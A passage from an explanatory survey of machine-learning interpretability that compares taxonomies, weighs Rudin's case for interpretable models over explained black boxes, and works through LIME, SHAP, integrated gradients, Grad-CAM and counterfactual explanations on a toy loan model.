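| One prediction | Path through a tree | Selected features; concept bottleneck | LIME; SHAP; counterfactual explanations |

The cells with few entries are all in the in-situ column, probably because a model that explains itself while predicting handles one input at a time. Its explanation is therefore local unless it does the same thing for every input. Zhang and colleagues describe one such exception, Dual-net, in which one network selects a single set of features for the whole population and a second network, trained jointly with it, predicts from those features.

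Regional tree regularisation comes closest to fitting the group cell. Ordinary tree regularisation penalises a network during training if a decision tree that imitates it needs long paths, which pushes the network towards behaviour that a small tree can reproduce. The regional version applies this penalty separately to different regions of the input space. But the trees aren't used to make the predictions, so the method isn't in-situ in the sense used here.

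Published counts of the cells depend heavily on definitions. Zhang and colleagues list eight "active" methods, which change a network or its training to make it more interpretable. Five are global, two are local and one is semi-local. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, found nearly the reverse in 50 papers:

| | Self-explaining | Post-hoc |
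|---|---|---|
| Local | 35 | 11 |
| Global | 1 | 3 |

Danilevsky and colleagues count attention as self-explaining, which puts many papers in their local self-explaining category. They surveyed explanations that justify predictions and left out work on how models behave in general, so finding only four global papers is poor evidence that such work is rare. Zhang and colleagues list around ten post-hoc methods for extracting rules from a whole network, many of them older than deep learning.

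In some fields, most methods share the same combination of stage and scope. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), on models that analyse tissue images, treats stage and scope as independent but reports that most methods in the field are post-hoc and local.

### Methods that fit badly

Testing with concept activation vectors, or **TCAV**, measures how much a concept such as stripes matters to a network's predictions of zebras. An analyst collects images with and without stripes and records the activity they cause in one of the network's inner layers. The analyst then finds a plane that separates the two sets of activity, and the direction perpendicular to this plane represents stripes. Finally, the analyst measures how strongly the zebra score responds to a tiny step in that direction and averages this response over many images.

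Zhang and colleagues classify TCAV as global because the average describes the concept's effect in general. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also lists it as post-hoc and global. But each measurement in the average concerns one image, and the direction belongs to one layer, so the method is also partly local and partly modular. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) found TCAV under "concept models" in one taxonomy and under "meta-explanation" in another. Counterfactual explanations appeared as "local" in one taxonomy and "example-based" in another, although they are both.

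Linear regression poses a different difficulty because the same number can be read directly from the interpretable model or computed with a standard post-hoc method. *Methods Overview* points out that a feature's Shapley value in this model, the quantity SHAP computes, is the feature's value times its weight, minus the average of that product.

Even Shapley values, which most authors call local, depend on how the model behaves on other inputs. Amoukou and Brunel consider a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. When feature 6 is negative, features 3 and 4 do not influence the prediction, but they can still receive nonzero Shapley values, because the calculation averages over situations in which feature 6 is unknown and so could be positive.

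### Which distinction do authors agree on?

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, compared ten taxonomies and found broad agreement on the distinction between local and global methods. Søgaard considers the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods inherently problematic. For a local method, "post-hoc" means after the prediction, while for a global method it means after training. A taxonomy that classifies methods by both timing and scope, like the grid above, therefore uses "post-hoc" inconsistently from one row to the next.

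The boundary between intrinsic and post-hoc methods is also gradual. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as a word's part of speech, in a network's internal activity. If developers train the probe together with the network during the last round of training, it is hard to say which kind of method it is.

Taxonomies that separate local from global explanations can still classify the same method differently. Six methods appeared in more than one of the taxonomies, and four of them were classified inconsistently on scope, timing or both. One taxonomy, for example, classified LIME as both local and global.

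Søgaard defines scope more strictly: a method is global if and only if it fits parameters to a sample of data. TCAV is then global because the analyst fits the separating plane, and group methods are local because they need no fitting. But read literally, this definition also makes LIME global, because LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of one input, although Søgaard lists it as local. Permutation feature importance fits nothing, so it would count as local even though it describes the whole dataset. It seems better to define scope by what an explanation is about, and to describe separately what data the method needs.

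Speith recommends that authors acknowledge overlaps between categories. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) does so by tagging each method on several dimensions instead of placing it on one branch of a tree. With such tags, TCAV could be labeled both global and modular.

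## Is it better to build an interpretable model than to explain a black box?

Rudin argued in a May 2019 essay in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, call for interpretable models rather than explanations of black boxes. The argument depends on whether developers can build such models without losing much accuracy, and on whether the models' own explanations are more reliable than post-hoc ones.

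### Short trees and scorecards

The simplest interpretable models are **sparse**, meaning that they use few features or few rules. Rudin gives a rule list that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS produced the entire model from data:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
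3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

To find such a model, the algorithm looks for the candidate with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

Here λ is the penalty for complexity. When λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

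There are far too many candidates to check them all, so older algorithms build a tree greedily, choosing the best single split at each step. This can fail, as it does in the toy loan model. Splitting the eight kinds of applicant by employment leaves equal numbers of approvals and refusals on each side, and so does any split by loan size. A greedy algorithm that stops when no split helps would stop at once and be wrong about half the applicants. But a tree that splits first by employment and then by whether the loan is larger than average gets every applicant right with four leaves. If size means the number of leaves and λ is 0.01, the objective is 0.04 for this tree and 0.51 for a tree with no splits. CORELS avoids this failure by searching for the best rule list overall, using theorems that rule out large parts of the search space. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

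A **scoring system** adds up whole-number points. Doctors have designed hundreds of them by hand. An algorithm called RiskSLIM now learns them from data by searching for whole-number weights between −10 and 10, most of them zero. One of its systems predicts rearrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests and one for being between 18 and 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. Other items include prior arrests under a local ordinance. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. Anyone can check that a 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2.

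### Additive models

Points are crude when the effect of a feature rises and then falls. An additive model, like the one that revealed the asthma effect, replaces them with a curve for each feature, so anyone can check a score by adding the heights of the curves. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a common way to learn these curves. It starts with flat curves and fits a very small decision tree, which uses only one feature, to the remaining errors. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve, then repeats this for the next feature, cycling through all the features many times.

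Curves alone can't represent interactions. In the toy loan model, the scores of salaried and self-employed applicants cancel out at every loan size, so the best additive model (by squared error) has two flat curves and gives everyone a score of 0. An EBM can fix this fully by including a heat map for the pair of features. But if the score were also multiplied by a third feature equally likely to be −1 or +1, heat maps for pairs would fail in the same way. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by high-order interactions. They remain competitive with neural networks on tabular (spreadsheet-like) data, particularly on small datasets.

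### Concept bottlenecks

Curves and points need features that mean something to people, and a pixel doesn't. A concept bottleneck creates meaningful features as an intermediate step. For an X-ray of a knee, it could work like this:

1. Developers choose concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and experts label the training images with them.
2. A neural network learns to predict the concepts from the image.
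3. A second model, often a simple linear one, predicts the severity of arthritis from the predicted concepts alone.

Developers can train the two parts together by minimising the error in the final prediction plus a multiple of the error in the concepts. The explanation is the list of predicted concepts. A doctor who sees that the network has predicted a bone spur that isn't there can correct the concept and rerun the last step.

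This design depends on expensive labels, and a prediction can use only the information in the concepts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* warns that such constraints can reduce accuracy. The first step is also still a black box, since the list of concepts doesn't explain why the network detected a bone spur.

A network can contain a concept layer without depending on it. *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models* (Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues) distinguishes strong interpretability, where the readable component contributes directly to the output, from weak interpretability, where it contributes only indirectly, for example through the loss during training. A concept bottleneck is strongly interpretable. A network that predicts concepts as a side task and bypasses them in its final prediction is only weakly interpretable, and its concepts could be irrelevant to a given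 prediction.

### Selecting features with LEX

LEX, a system by Senetaire and colleagues, needs no named concepts. It uses a selector to choose features and a predictor to make predictions from them. For each case, the selector gives every feature a probability of selection, and the system uses these probabilities to draw a **mask**, a list of ones and zeros marking which features are selected. It replaces the unselected features with plausible values, either from a generative model or from another record in the data, and averages the predictor's outputs over many masks and replacements.

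The selector's probabilities are the explanation. Training adjusts the networks to maximise

Σ log p(y | x) − λ × (expected number of features kept), summed over the training cases

The first term is the log-likelihood, which is high when the system gives high probability to the outcomes that occurred. The second is a penalty that discourages the selector from keeping every feature, since a selection that leaves nothing out would explain nothing. In their experiments, Senetaire and colleagues fixed the share of features to keep instead of using a penalty.

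The values used to fill the gaps affect whether the selection explains anything. If the system filled every gap with a zero, the selector in the toy loan model could remove loan size whenever the right answer is "approve" and employment whenever it is "refuse". The predictor could then get every case right by checking which feature was zero, even though neither feature alone predicts the outcome. The selection would be useless as an explanation. Random plausible values prevent this because the predictor can no longer tell which feature is missing.

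The in-situ and post-hoc settings each have two versions:

| Regime | Outcomes to match | What training changes | What the selection explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free In-Situ | True outcomes | Selector and predictor | The new system |
| Fixed-predictor In-Situ | True outcomes | Selector only | The selector and predictor combined |
| Self Post-Hoc | The predictor's own outputs when it sees every feature | Selector only | The existing predictor |
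| Surrogate Post-Hoc | A black box's outputs | Selector and a new predictor | An imitation of the black box |

Senetaire and colleagues tested the in-situ version on images of a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing. The task was to name the digit, so any pixel selected from the clothing counted as an error. When it kept about 10% of the pixels, LEX with random fillings made fewer such errors than LIME, SHAP and a faster version of SHAP did when explaining an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy was similar to that classifier's 97%. This is good evidence that LEX finds where the useful information is, but weaker evidence that it is more faithful, because a post-hoc method should show what the classifier used, even if that was the clothing.

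### Rudin's case

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations mainly because they can be unfaithful to the model. If a simple model agrees with a black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that explanations "must be wrong". That is true of simplified copies of a model but not of every post-hoc method, since a program can query a model and report its responses exactly.

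Explanations can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Heat maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label, so showing only the map for the correct label can make both the method and the classifier look better than they are.

Other objections to black boxes concern the people who use them. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to consider it themselves. A judge could see this omission in a transparent model, but many may not know about it in COMPAS. Staff also enter more than 130 COMPAS inputs by hand. If each input has a 1% chance of a typing error and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms would contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

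Rudin suggests a rule that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would still allow black boxes where they are clearly more accurate, so the disagreement is largely about how often they are.

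### How much accuracy does an interpretable model cost?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. A well-known chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, has no numbers on its axes and is not based on data. Rudin argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features.

The three-rule list for Broward County had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but we can learn little from it about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO is more relevant. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead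 and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable and black-box models on that data.

In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Rudin's team improved performance more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and training again. This is one researcher's experience, but if it is typical, comparisons on fixed datasets understate the value of interpretable models.

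Systematic comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data:

- Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared nine kinds of additive model with a random forest and XGBoost, which combines many small trees. They used ten datasets with between 500 and 250,000 cases. The additive models generally did as well as the two complex methods or better, and two kinds of EBM were among the three best methods overall.
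- Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.
- Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that covered 430 datasets. Neither additive models nor neural networks won consistently.

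The choice of interpretable model also matters, especially for predicting quantities. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best, and ordinary linear models were near the bottom. For predicting categories, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and most of the other methods had overlapping results. Methods that enforce sparsity took much longer to train. The study had no black-box baseline, so it can't directly measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. But it suggests that a lender who tries only linear regression may conclude too early that it needs a black box.

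Some evidence, however, suggests that interpretable models can be less accurate. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* reports that combining many decision trees greatly improves their performance but makes them harder to interpret. *XNNTab* (2025) tested a neural network designed to be interpretable and found that it matched XGBoost on two datasets but was slightly less accurate on a third, a small loss that can matter if a model makes millions of decisions.

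Rudin acknowledges that deep networks are much more accurate than simple models on images. The proposed alternative is an in-situ network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and computes its prediction from a weighted sum of the similarities. For example, it might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers derived them, so some interpretability is possible without losing much accuracy. However, the network's measure of similarity is itself hard to interpret.

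*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many interesting problems have no adequate interpretable model. It cites the argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin, however, wrote in 2018 that she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Neither claim settles which kind of model a particular hospital or lender should use, but it can find out by training both.

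### Learning rules directly or extracting them afterwards

A 2023 experiment tested whether a post-hoc method describes a black box better than a model built without access to the black box. On six public datasets, including credit and rearrest records, researchers trained random forests and compared two sets of rules. GLocalX built its rules by merging explanations of the forest's individual predictions. JRip, a rule-learning algorithm from the 1990s, learned its rules directly from the data. JRip's rules were slightly more accurate than GLocalX's and agreed with the forest slightly more often. In a second comparison, an additive model with pairwise interactions beat MAPLE, a post-hoc method based on local linear models, in both accuracy and agreement with the black box on every dataset.

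This result is surprising because GLocalX was designed to imitate the forest and JRip wasn't. The likely reason is that models trained well on the same data tend to make the same predictions. But the test was not entirely even, because JRip learned from 80% of the data, while GLocalX had only 20% to build its rules from after the forest had used 60%. GLocalX also tended to produce shorter rules. For the second comparison, the researchers averaged MAPLE's local weights into a single set for all cases, which discards the detail that makes local explanations useful. The experiment is therefore better evidence against post-hoc explanations of whole models than against explanations of single predictions.

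### The Rashomon effect

In the same experiment, JRip and GLocalX produced very different rules that agreed with the forest about equally often. This is an example of the **Rashomon effect**, in which many models predict equally well but give different explanations. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why accurate interpretable models should be common. This is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available. Finite data often can't distinguish between these models, so the set may be large and varied. A large set is more likely to contain a simple model, which would be both accurate and interpretable. This is a reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. In image recognition, for instance, no short list of rules about pixels comes close to the best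 accuracy.

The same effect limits what people can learn about the world from any explanation. Suppose that, in a lender's records, people with high incomes nearly always have large savings. A scorecard based on income and one based on savings may be equally accurate. An applicant with a high income and no savings gets a loan under the first scorecard but not under the second. The scorecard used is a faithful explanation of each decision, but neither scorecard shows that income or savings determines who repays.

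Additive models have this problem too. Chang and colleagues found that different training algorithms can lead to contradictory explanations, even though four of the kinds of additive model they tested were within 0.2% of each other on a standard measure of accuracy. Rudin sees having many good models as an advantage, because experts can choose one that makes sense to them. But a lender could also choose the one whose explanations look best to a regulator.

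### Does an interpretable model explain itself?

Interpretable models do not always provide good explanations without further work. *No silver bullet* argues that an explanation read from a decision tree can be correct but contain many irrelevant conditions. For example, a tree might first split applicants by whether they are salaried and then, on both branches, approve everyone with a high income. The path to approval for a salaried applicant includes both conditions, although a high income alone is enough. An algorithm can quickly remove such conditions from trees and rule lists, so this problem is a reason to process interpretable models further rather than avoid them.

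A more serious problem arises when only part of a network is interpretable. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* gives the example of neural modular networks, which answer a question by running a readable sequence of steps, such as finding items, filtering them and taking the largest number. But each step is a black box, and nothing guarantees that the "filter" module actually filters. The paper also explains why attention fails to measure each word's importance. By the time a network applies attention, earlier layers may have mixed information from several words, so a high weight on one position needn't mean that the word there mattered. A concept bottleneck could have a similar fault if the number labelled "bone spur" also carried other information about the image.

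These examples weaken the claim that a deep network is more trustworthy because its designers call it inherently interpretable, though they don't undermine a five-line scorecard, where every calculation is visible.

### Post-hoc explanations in science

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that a post-hoc explanation can produce knowledge even if it describes the model imperfectly, because scientists care about the natural phenomenon as well as the model trained on it. An explanation might suggest that a certain protein drives a disease, which researchers can then test in the laboratory. If the experiment confirms the link, they have learned something about the disease, even if the explanation missed some details of the model. Oh calls this mediated understanding. Under a second principle, bounded factivity, an approximation can be good enough if its limits are explicit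 and tests support it, as with the simplified models that scientists already use.

Like Lipton, Oh compares models with human experts. Studies have found that what experts attend to often differs from the reasoning they report, yet people trust experts with good records. This comparison supports relying on an accurate model more than on the explanation, because a doctor with a good record at diagnosis can still be wrong about how they reached one.

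Oh's defence covers less than its title suggests. Oh considers only accessible models, leaves out generative ones, and assumes that the explanation method does better than chance. Most importantly, Oh relies on a later experiment to catch mistakes. No such experiment follows a loan rejection, and the applicant is owed the actual basis of the decision. Oh's argument is therefore compatible with most of Rudin's, because Rudin is concerned with high-stakes decisions and accepts black boxes as tools for discovering knowledge.

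### Looking beyond both camps

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* argues that neither post-hoc nor intrinsic methods have been very successful. Researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods that others then show to be unfaithful, and claims about intrinsic methods are often disproved too. According to the paper, industry probably can't follow Rudin's advice either, because many companies lack the expertise to build specialised interpretable models and rely on general-purpose ones. This objection is stronger for systems that process text than for credit scoring, where companies can train an EBM with free software.

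The paper describes three alternatives that train flexible models with explanation in mind. In the first, developers train a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. This category includes L2X and INVASE, two earlier systems that Senetaire and colleagues show are special cases of LEX. The category has the same problem as those systems, which is that a selector can pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of features.

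The second approach makes faithfulness easier to measure. The comprehensiveness test removes the words marked as important in an explanation and measures how much the prediction changes. An ordinary language model may not have been trained on text with gaps, so its prediction might change merely because the input is unfamiliar. Developers can avoid this by removing random words during training. They can then search for the explanation that scores best on the test, without restricting the network's design. Researchers have done this with the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2. The search can be slow, and the explanation it finds may not be faithful if the test is a poor measure of faithfulness.

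In the third approach, the model explains itself in words, as chatbots do, although the paper found little evidence that these explanations were faithful. The first two approaches require control over training, so a lender that builds its own model can use them, but an auditor who receives a finished model cannot.

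## How is a single prediction explained after the fact?

An auditor who can't retrain a model can still explain its predictions one at a time. The four main families of methods are LIME, Shapley values, gradient methods and counterfactual explanations. The toy loan model shows how their explanations differ for a self-employed applicant who asks for a loan of size 2, scores −2 and is refused.

### Why look only near one input?

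One reason, illustrated by Molnar's apartment example, is that a complicated function can be nearly linear close to one point. Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017), in *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, add that a small section of the function is more likely to be monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls.

*Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) surveys only local methods because understanding a model's whole logic often requires a special type of model or major changes to an existing one.

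In the toy model, suppose the applicant changes the loan size by a and employment by b. The new score is

(2 + a)(−1 + b) = −2 − a + 2b + ab

The terms −2 − a + 2b are the linear approximation, and ab is its error. If a and b are both 0.1, the error is 0.01. If employment stays fixed, b is 0 and the approximation is exact for every loan size. But employment can't change by a small amount, since moving from self-employment to a salaried job means b = 2. If the applicant also reduces the loan by 1, the approximation gives a score of 3, while the model gives 1.

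### LIME

LIME is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, it needs only the ability to query the black box:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Create variants by removing parts at random, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
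3. Record the black box's prediction for each variant.
4. Give more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
5. Select at most K parts and fit a linear model to the weighted predictions.

Formally, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which is infinite if g uses more than K parts and zero otherwise. L measures how badly g fits the black box near the input x:

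L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the variants z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which parts of x each variant keeps. D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight πₓ falls as variants get further from x.

LIME explains a prediction with a short list of parts of the input and a weight for each. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. For one post, the classifier relied on words from the message header, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

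The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the number of variants and the speed of the model. With 5,000 variants, explaining a prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

A simplified version of LIME for the loan model can use all eight kinds of applicant instead of random variants, the original features instead of ones and zeros, and no limit on complexity. With straight-line distance and a kernel width of 1, the weights are −0.96 for loan size and +1.73 for employment. The applicant can learn from these weights that a smaller loan or a salaried job would raise the score, but not that a smaller loan would lower the score of someone with a salaried job.

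LIME gives each part of an input one weight, even if the part's effect depends on the other parts. *Post Hoc, Local and Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) gives the example of a model that scores how positive a text is. The model gives "It's good and beautiful" a score of 0.95, "It's good and" 0.89, "beautiful" alone 0.90, and an empty text 0.49. Adding "beautiful" raises the score by 0.41 when there are no other words but by only 0.06 when the rest of the sentence is present, and a single weight can't describe both effects.

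The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels photographs "retro" for their sepia tone, greying out patches can't reveal that reason, because the tone belongs to the whole image.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to the features of a prediction under the name SHAP. The value for feature i is

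φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i. The term v(S) is the expected prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. The difference in the second bracket is how much that expectation changes when the person also learns feature i. The fraction weights each change so that φᵢ is the average change over all the orders in which the person could learn the features.

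For the refused applicant, the calculation needs four numbers:

- Knowing nothing, the expected score is 0, the average over all applicants.
- Knowing only that the loan size is 2, it is still 0, because salaried applicants score 2 and self-employed ones −2.
- Knowing only that the applicant is self-employed, it is again 0, because the scores for the four loan sizes cancel out.
- Knowing both, it is −2.

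Learning the loan size first doesn't change the prediction, and learning the employment next lowers it by 2. In the opposite order, learning the loan size lowers the prediction by the full 2. Averaging the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of −1.

The applicant learns that the score is 2 below average and that each feature accounts for half of the shortfall. The applicant can't tell from the values that the combination is the problem, or what to change. A salaried applicant who asks for a loan of size −2 also scores −2 and gets the same two values, but needs to ask for a larger loan instead of a smaller one.

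The effect of the combination is clearer in the decision than in the score. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues show in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that, for a yes-or-no outcome, v(S) is the probability that the features in S are sufficient for that outcome. In the toy model, the probability of refusal is 50% for a random applicant. It is still 50% if we know only that the applicant asks for a loan of size 2, or only that they are self-employed, but it is 100% if both are true. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 25 percentage points, but the probabilities show that neither has any effect without the other.

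#### What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't make a prediction with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the model's predictions over the values the missing feature might have had. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction over cases that match the known features, S. Treating the features as independent makes the calculation easier, because a program can then draw the missing values from the whole dataset.

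The two versions can give very different explanations when features are correlated. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and savings in the data always rise in step with income. Under the definition, learning someone's savings reveals their income, so savings receive half the credit even though the model never uses them. Under the independence assumption, savings correctly receive nothing, but the program must query the model about people with high incomes and no savings, who never appear in the data.

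Another shortcut replaces each missing feature with its average, which is exact for linear models with independent features. In the toy model, a missing employment value becomes 0, halfway between self-employed and salaried. All three versions give the refused applicant the same values because the features are independent and the score is linear in each one separately.

#### Guarantees and cost

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up a contribution from each feature, only Shapley values have all of these properties:

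- **Local accuracy**: the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.
- **Missingness**: a feature that is absent from the input receives zero.
- **Consistency**: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its contribution doesn't fall.

LIME with its usual settings can violate the first and last. In the toy example, its linear model gives the applicant −1.99 instead of −2, a small error that grows as the kernel widens. But the proof assumes a definition of what removing a feature means, so it can't determine whether savings should get half the credit or none.

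Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for every set of features, and 30 features form more than a billion sets. Kernel SHAP reduces the work by sampling sets and fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that recover the Shapley values. With four features, a set that keeps one or three features gets a weight of 0.25, and a set that keeps two gets 0.125. LIME would give the most weight to sets that keep the most features, since those are closest to the original input.

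### Gradient methods

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses gradients, the slopes of a network's output, to make **saliency maps**. These show how strongly a class score, such as the score for "dog", responds to each pixel. The paper justifies the maps by the same linear approximation as above. A map needs very little computation because it takes a single backward pass through the network. It shows only the size of each slope, not whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

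The refused applicant's slope of −1 in loan size correctly shows that a smaller loan would help if employment stayed the same. It doesn't show how much smaller the loan would have to be for approval, or that the slope is +1 for a salaried applicant. The slope in employment is 2, which is harder to use because employment can't change gradually.

#### Integrated gradients

The output's slope with respect to a feature can be zero even when the feature matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a plain gradient gives x no importance, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

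Their solution, **integrated gradients**, compares the input with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, the slope is 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half, so x gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. In practice, the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding up the attributions to check that there were enough calculations.

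With a baseline of zero for both features, integrated gradients give the refused applicant −1 for loan size and −1 for employment, the same as the Shapley values. Other baselines give other answers:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Loan size | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features zero | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Salaried applicant, loan of size 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Self-employed applicant, loan of size −1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

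The last two baselines are both approved applicants with the same score, but using one attributes the refusal entirely to employment, while using the other attributes it entirely to loan size. Each explanation correctly describes how the refused applicant differs from that particular person, so an explanation that doesn't state its baseline is incomplete.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the 1, while Shapley values give each number half. The researchers call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective. They had also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type that treats interchangeable features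 equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four sets of conditions that do single out the method.

#### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply gradients to a network's inner layers instead of its pixels. The method works on convolutional networks, which process an image into feature maps, grids of numbers that show where the network has detected particular patterns. It uses the last convolutional layer, where the maps represent complex patterns, such as parts of objects, but still record their positions:

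1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, such as "cat".
2. Calculate the slope of the cat score with respect to every position in every feature map.
3. Average the slopes within each map to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace negative results with zero.

Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 5, the result is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, so this part of the image lights up. Where the values are 1 and 5, the result is −0.5, which becomes 0.

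The output is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Computing it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The map can show that the network relied on the region with the cat, but not why it chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat. It also omits evidence against the class, which step 4 discards. Grad-CAM can't explain the loan model's prediction for the applicant because that model has no feature maps.

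### Counterfactual explanations

A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They proposed such explanations so that people could understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without having to know how the model works.

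To find one, a program searches for an altered input x′ that is close to the original x and has a score close to the target y′. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. The distance d adds up the changes to the features, after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies. This favours explanations that change only a few features. For a neural network, the search can use the same optimisation algorithms as training. Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points, because a single search can get stuck, and the different results can serve as alternative explanations.

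In the toy model, a program can try every possibility. A self-employed applicant who asked for a loan of size 1 would still have scored −1, but a request of −1 would have scored +1, and the lender would have approved it. A salaried applicant who asked for a loan of size 2 would have scored +2. Wachter and colleagues suggest a distance that divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is 1.5 for loan size and 1 for employment. The two counterfactuals are then equally close, at 3/1.5 = 2 and 2/1 = 2. Without this scaling, the distances would be 3 and 2, and the program would choose the counterfactual with the salaried job.

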